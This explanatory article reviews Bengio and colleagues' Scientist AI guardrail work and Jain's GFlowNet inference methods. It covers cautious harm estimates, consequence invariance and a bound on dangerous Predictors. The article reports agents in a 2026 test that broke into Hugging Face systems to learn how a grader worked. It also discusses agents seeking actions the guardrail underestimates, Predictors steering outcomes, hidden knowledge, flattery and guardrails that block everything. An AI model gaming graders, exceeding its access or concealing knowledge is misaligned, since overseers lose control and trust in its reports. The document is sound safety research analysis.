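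The estimate is high enough at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so if the true theory had a prior of 10%, α would have to be below 0.5%. If its prior were one in a million, α would have to be below one in 20 million, and the guardrail would have to consider some very improbable theories. Developers do not know which theory is true, so they cannot use its prior to set α.

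Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a small simulation. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, with payoffs that depended on one of 1,024 possible hidden rules. A payoff above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the run, so the agent's rewards conflicted with its safety. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to one, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The cautious rule had no clear advantage over the plain average, even in a test where the computer could list every hypothesis and the true one was always on the list.

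Because there are too many theories to list, finding the cautious ones is a hard search problem, and the guardrail would have to solve it while the agent waits. Bengio and colleagues suggest using amortized inference both to estimate the posterior and to carry out the search. They cite several papers, including the 2024 work on language models and diffusion models that Jain co-wrote, as evidence that estimating the posterior is feasible. They add that approximating the set of theories the guardrail should keep is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

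### Wrong priors, missing theories and excessive caution

The prior depends on the language in which the system writes its theories, since each extra bit of description halves a theory's probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the choice of language is an open question. If stating C took three more bits in a different language, C's prior would be an eighth as large relative to the others. The average harm would fall from 9.6% to 1.9%, and the guardrail would allow the action. The cautious rule is less sensitive to the choice of language because C would still have a posterior of 1.4%, so any α below that would keep C and its estimate of 90%.

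Enough data will outweigh a poor prior only if the theories predict different data. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when someone records harm. The two make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so the evidence cannot favor either one until somebody tampers with the records. A small enough α will very probably keep both theories, and the guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is a harm under the true theory.

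The problem is more serious when the true theory is missing from the system's whole class of hypotheses. As Lahlou, Jain and Bengio explain in their work on DEUP, the spread of a posterior shows how much the available hypotheses disagree. They may all agree that an action is safe because none of them can represent the danger. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose putting no limit on the length of the system's theories, so that the class is rich enough. In the 2024 paper, they say that even if the true theory is missing, the posterior will settle on the theories closest to it, given independent data. But "closest" here means best at predicting the data overall, and these theories may still be wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues also hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, which might remove the need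 for one complete and correct theory. DEUP instead learns from observed errors. This works better for predicting the properties of molecules than for predicting catastrophes, because developers cannot collect many examples of irreversible harm.

Protecting against missing or improbable theories makes excessive caution more likely. Suppose another theory, with a posterior of 1%, predicts a 90% chance of harm from every action. It would add only about 0.9 percentage points to the average, but if the cautious rule kept it, the guardrail would block everything. Bengio and colleagues recognize that some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions no matter how much data the system collects. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behavior to the agent, and they list a limit on overcaution among the open problems.

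Another open problem on their list is that the agent may learn to seek actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. An error that is rare among ordinary actions could then be common among the actions the agent proposes. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent and should use extra computation on suspicious cases. The predictor's own training could also cause errors on dangerous questions, which Bengio and colleagues address with the safety theorem in the 2026 paper.

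## Explanations in language and prediction without goals

The Scientist AI would state its theories and arguments in language, so its samplers would have to handle text as well as molecules and graphs. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) took a step toward this by treating a chain of reasoning as a hypothesis to infer. Jain and Edward Hu contributed equally to the paper, and Bengio is a co-author. It appeared at a conference in 2024.

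### Reasoning as inference

Let X be a question, Y its answer and Z a chain of reasoning that leads from one to the other. If the training data contain only X and Y, then Z is a *latent variable*, something nobody observes but which helps explain why Y follows X. A language model gives a probability to any text, including the combined text XZY, so Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a chain:

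p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

The sum runs over every possible chain Z′. Scoring one chain is easy, but there are too many to add up all their scores. The model also can't simply write good chains, because it works from left to right and must choose the words of Z before it reaches Y.

One of the paper's examples is a story that begins "The cat was hungry" and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry. With some invented probabilities for two possible middle sentences:

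| Middle sentence | Prior (probability after the beginning) | Likelihood of the ending | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ate a mouse. | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.0020 |
| She waited by the door. | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

Writing from left to right, the model would produce the second sentence two and a half times as often as the first, but under the posterior the first is ten times as likely as the second.

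Hu and colleagues use two copies of a language model. One stays fixed and computes the reward, p(XZY). They train the other as a GFlowNet, using a loss related to trajectory balance, to sample each chain with probability proportional to that reward. For a new question, the trained copy samples several chains and the fixed copy generates an answer from each, which approximates the posterior predictive.

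A test with random numbers shows how this differs from maximizing a reward. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, a language model strongly favored some numbers. PPO training taught it to give valid numbers but left the bias, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training almost removed the bias, cutting the KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch with a uniform distribution, from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

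### The experiments and their successors

In the story-infilling experiment, the model had to write the fourth sentence of a five-sentence story, given the other four. Hu and colleagues trained on 900 stories and tested on 100 others. On a measure of similarity to the original sentence, the GFlowNet scored 0.184, compared with 0.094 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 0.081 for prompting. GPT-4, acting as a judge, ranked the methods in the same order.

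Two experiments on reasoning used a version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In the first, the model classified passages about movies as objective or subjective. The GFlowNet wrote ten reasons for each passage, and the majority of the resulting answers determined the classification. In the second, the model added and subtracted integers with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan the steps. It trained on problems with three or four numbers, and problems with five numbers tested whether the skill generalized. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

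| Method | Passages, 10 training examples | Passages, 20 examples | Passages, 50 examples | Arithmetic, 3 numbers | Arithmetic, 4 numbers | Arithmetic, 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | not tested | not tested | not tested | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
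| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The GFlowNet classified passages best when it had only 10 or 20 labeled examples, but with 50, supervised fine-tuning did slightly better. In arithmetic, the GFlowNet's lead was largest on problems with four numbers. It also did best on the longer problems, though it solved fewer than half of them. PPO failed at arithmetic partly because the fixed model's scores were a poor measure of reasoning quality. PPO found chains that scored highly but were not valid calculator instructions.

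These models are small and the tasks are easy by current standards, so the results are useful now as a comparison of training methods. The method also has a limit that would remain at any scale. It "improves inference but not the knowledge in the LM", as Hu and colleagues write, so a perfect sampler will reproduce a common misconception if the language model gives it a high probability.

Jain has since co-written two papers that take language-model reasoning in other directions. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025), on which Jain is fourth of ten authors, made this kind of training faster. Several processors write answers continuously while another updates the model, which works because trajectory balance can learn from answers that an older version of the model wrote. On grade-school math problems, training took about a fiftieth as long as with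 the only other method of comparable accuracy. In a red-teaming test, using four processors instead of one cut the time from 11.9 hours to 1.7, but the prompts became less varied (their average distance fell from 0.65 to 0.42).

The second paper is *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Vineet Jain and colleagues, 2025). Moksh Jain is the last of its twelve authors. In the basic method, a model writes 16 solutions to a problem, then repeatedly reads four of them at random and writes an improved one, until it has 16 new solutions. After ten rounds, the program picks one solution at random. The basic method uses no GFlowNet and requires no training. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 43.9% to 73.2%, compared with 68.3% for a majority vote using the same number of solutions.

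Venkatraman and colleagues expect the solutions to become more alike with each round. On a programming benchmark, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate solution fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. This is a reasonable tradeoff for better answers on average, but in a guardrail, the explanation that disappears might be the only one that predicts harm.

### The Explainer

The Scientist AI papers take up the 2023 idea of inferring an explanation. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that a network's immediate answer is like human intuition, which can be incoherent and easy to manipulate. They propose letting the system spend extra time looking for short explanations that make its answer less uncertain, and cite Hu and Jain's work as a similar use of a GFlowNet objective. They would also require the statements in an explanation to be jointly probable, a requirement they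 say was missing from OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models.

In the 2026 paper, the Explainer does this. It suggests a small set of statements relevant to a question, the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true, and the system averages its answer over the possibilities. Bengio and colleagues cite the Hu and Jain paper, with two others on chains of thought, when they introduce the Explainer. The Hu and Jain paper is the only work by Jain in their reference list. They require a training objective whose single optimum is the posterior, but do not say it must be a GFlowNet objective.

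Hu and colleagues had already noted that Z could be a set of statements instead of a string of words, but they did not try this. The larger change is in the scoring, since their reward measures how probable a text is, whereas the Predictor is supposed to estimate whether a statement is true.

To make that possible, Bengio and colleagues would first separate facts from claims, a step they call *epistemic contextualization*. They would treat direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that someone said something. In an example from *AI Safety*, a company's announcement that its product is safe becomes evidence that the company said so. Whether the product is safe remains a latent variable, which the Explainer must include among its statements.

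Suppose the product has a 70% prior probability of being safe, and the company would call it safe 95% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it were not. The company's announcement that the product is safe raises the probability of safety only to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.240), or about 73%. A system that learned to continue the company's text would repeat that the product is safe.

Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn what "the product is safe" means because the same fact helps explain many records, such as test results, complaints and translations of both. Unlike Hu and Jain, they would not start from a pretrained language model, although they think experiments that do so could provide useful evidence.

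### Rewards for explaining and rewards for outcomes

Bengio and colleagues object to reinforcement learning from human feedback because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. *AI Safety* illustrates what pursuing an outcome can lead to with a 2026 cybersecurity test in which OpenAI agents found a shortcut to the correct answers, then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make those answers look legitimate.

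This is a problem for building the Scientist AI with Jain's methods, because Hu and colleagues describe GFlowNets as "diversity-seeking reinforcement learning algorithms". Matching a reward instead of maximizing it does not remove the problem. If users rate a flattering answer 3 and an honest one 1, a GFlowNet trained perfectly on those ratings will give the flattering one three times out of four.

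What matters is where the reward comes from. *Consequence invariance*, in its informal version, says that nothing in training may favor a Predictor because of the effects its answers have, or should have, once people use them. The ban covers predicted effects as well as observed ones. Applied to several possible rewards, the rule gives these results:

| Reward | Depends on what the answer causes? | Allowed by the rule? |
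|---|---|---|
| Prior × likelihood of fixed data | No | Yes |
| Probability of XZY under a fixed language model | No | Yes, but it favors likely text over truth |
| Agreement with a stored answer to a math problem | No | Yes, but the target may differ from the posterior |
| Success at a task in the outside world | Yes | No |
| Predicted human approval | Yes | No |
| A harmful reply from another model | Yes | No |

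Bartoldson and colleagues used the third, fifth and sixth of these rewards with the same trajectory balance loss. A developer could therefore use Jain's training methods in ways that satisfy or violate consequence invariance. The rule is not enough by itself, since a model could pick up human goals from text without any reward for outcomes, as in the second row. Contextualization is meant to address this problem.

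The rule also applies to people's choices. A company that trained two Predictors and released the one its customers preferred would break the rule, because customers' reactions are effects of the answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. Developers may also record those effects and add them to the data for a later training run, as long as they do not use them to reward or select the current Predictor.

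Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. If two possible futures share the same past and are equally probable under the prior, swapping them, along with everything that refers to them, must swap an invariant Predictor's answers in the same way. In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecast influences the direction. If the Predictor forecasts a 70% chance of moving up from 3, it must forecast a 30% chance of moving up from −3.

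It therefore cannot steer the number toward 5 from both places, which would require favoring "up" at both. But it could steer toward zero by forecasting a 30% chance of "up" at 3 and 70% at −3. Invariance rules out a preference between futures that mirror each other, but not a goal that mirroring leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues point out this limit and add that it is difficult to test from a system's behavior whether its training was invariant.

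### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A perfectly trained Predictor would match the posterior, but real training stops earlier, and one of the many imperfect Predictors it might produce could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail in place, releasing its answers raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. Their theorem says that at every step of training:

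probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both numbers are defined using bands of Predictors with about the same training loss. *R_shell* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are still random. *C_bad* is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the bound is 1, so it provides no guarantee.

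The proof takes a few lines if one assumes that C_bad is a fixed finite number, but showing that the product is small is difficult. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. For C_bad, they argue that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing toward harm, so it could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident.

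The result in the chatbot example depends mostly on the errors being independent. If one flaw, such as a failure to recognize slow psychological harm, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that their figures are only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can vary without much change in its loss.

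The sampler that never found hypothesis C is a possible example. It underestimates the harm of every action that is dangerous only under C, so one omission produces many errors in the same direction without any goal. If training tends to miss the same hypotheses, C_bad could be large even though nobody rewarded a harmful outcome.

Nobody can calculate either number for a realistic system. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none would not prove it. The argument also has to assume that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole series of answers, because many small permitted risks can add up. It does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor.

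### Untested assumptions and hidden knowledge

Contextualization still has no finished algorithm, and the argument for accuracy depends on assumptions about language that Bengio and colleagues have not yet tested. They assume that the best explanations of the data will usually include facts about the world as well as facts about what people say, and that the Predictor will understand factual statements even on subjects where its training data contains almost nothing but claims. They propose checking whether its answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X".

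An older criticism from outside the program applies to any safety case based on honest answers. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is that a network's answers may not reflect the information it has computed internally. A network monitoring a power plant might detect that someone has tampered with a sensor, yet still report the sensor's reading because a human observer would have done so.

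Bengio and colleagues reply that their system would reason through explicit statements, and the Predictor would give each one a probability. An explanation that sounded plausible but did not support its conclusion would make these probabilities inconsistent, which training would penalize. People could also ask about the fact itself, such as whether anyone has tampered with the sensor, instead of asking what an observer would say.

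They concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may hold knowledge that it cannot put into words. They argue that a hidden process that used such knowledge to cause harm would either show up in the explanations or require coordinated errors that the theorem makes improbable. The claim about coordinated errors depends on C_bad × R_shell being small, so it cannot reassure anyone who doubts that it is.
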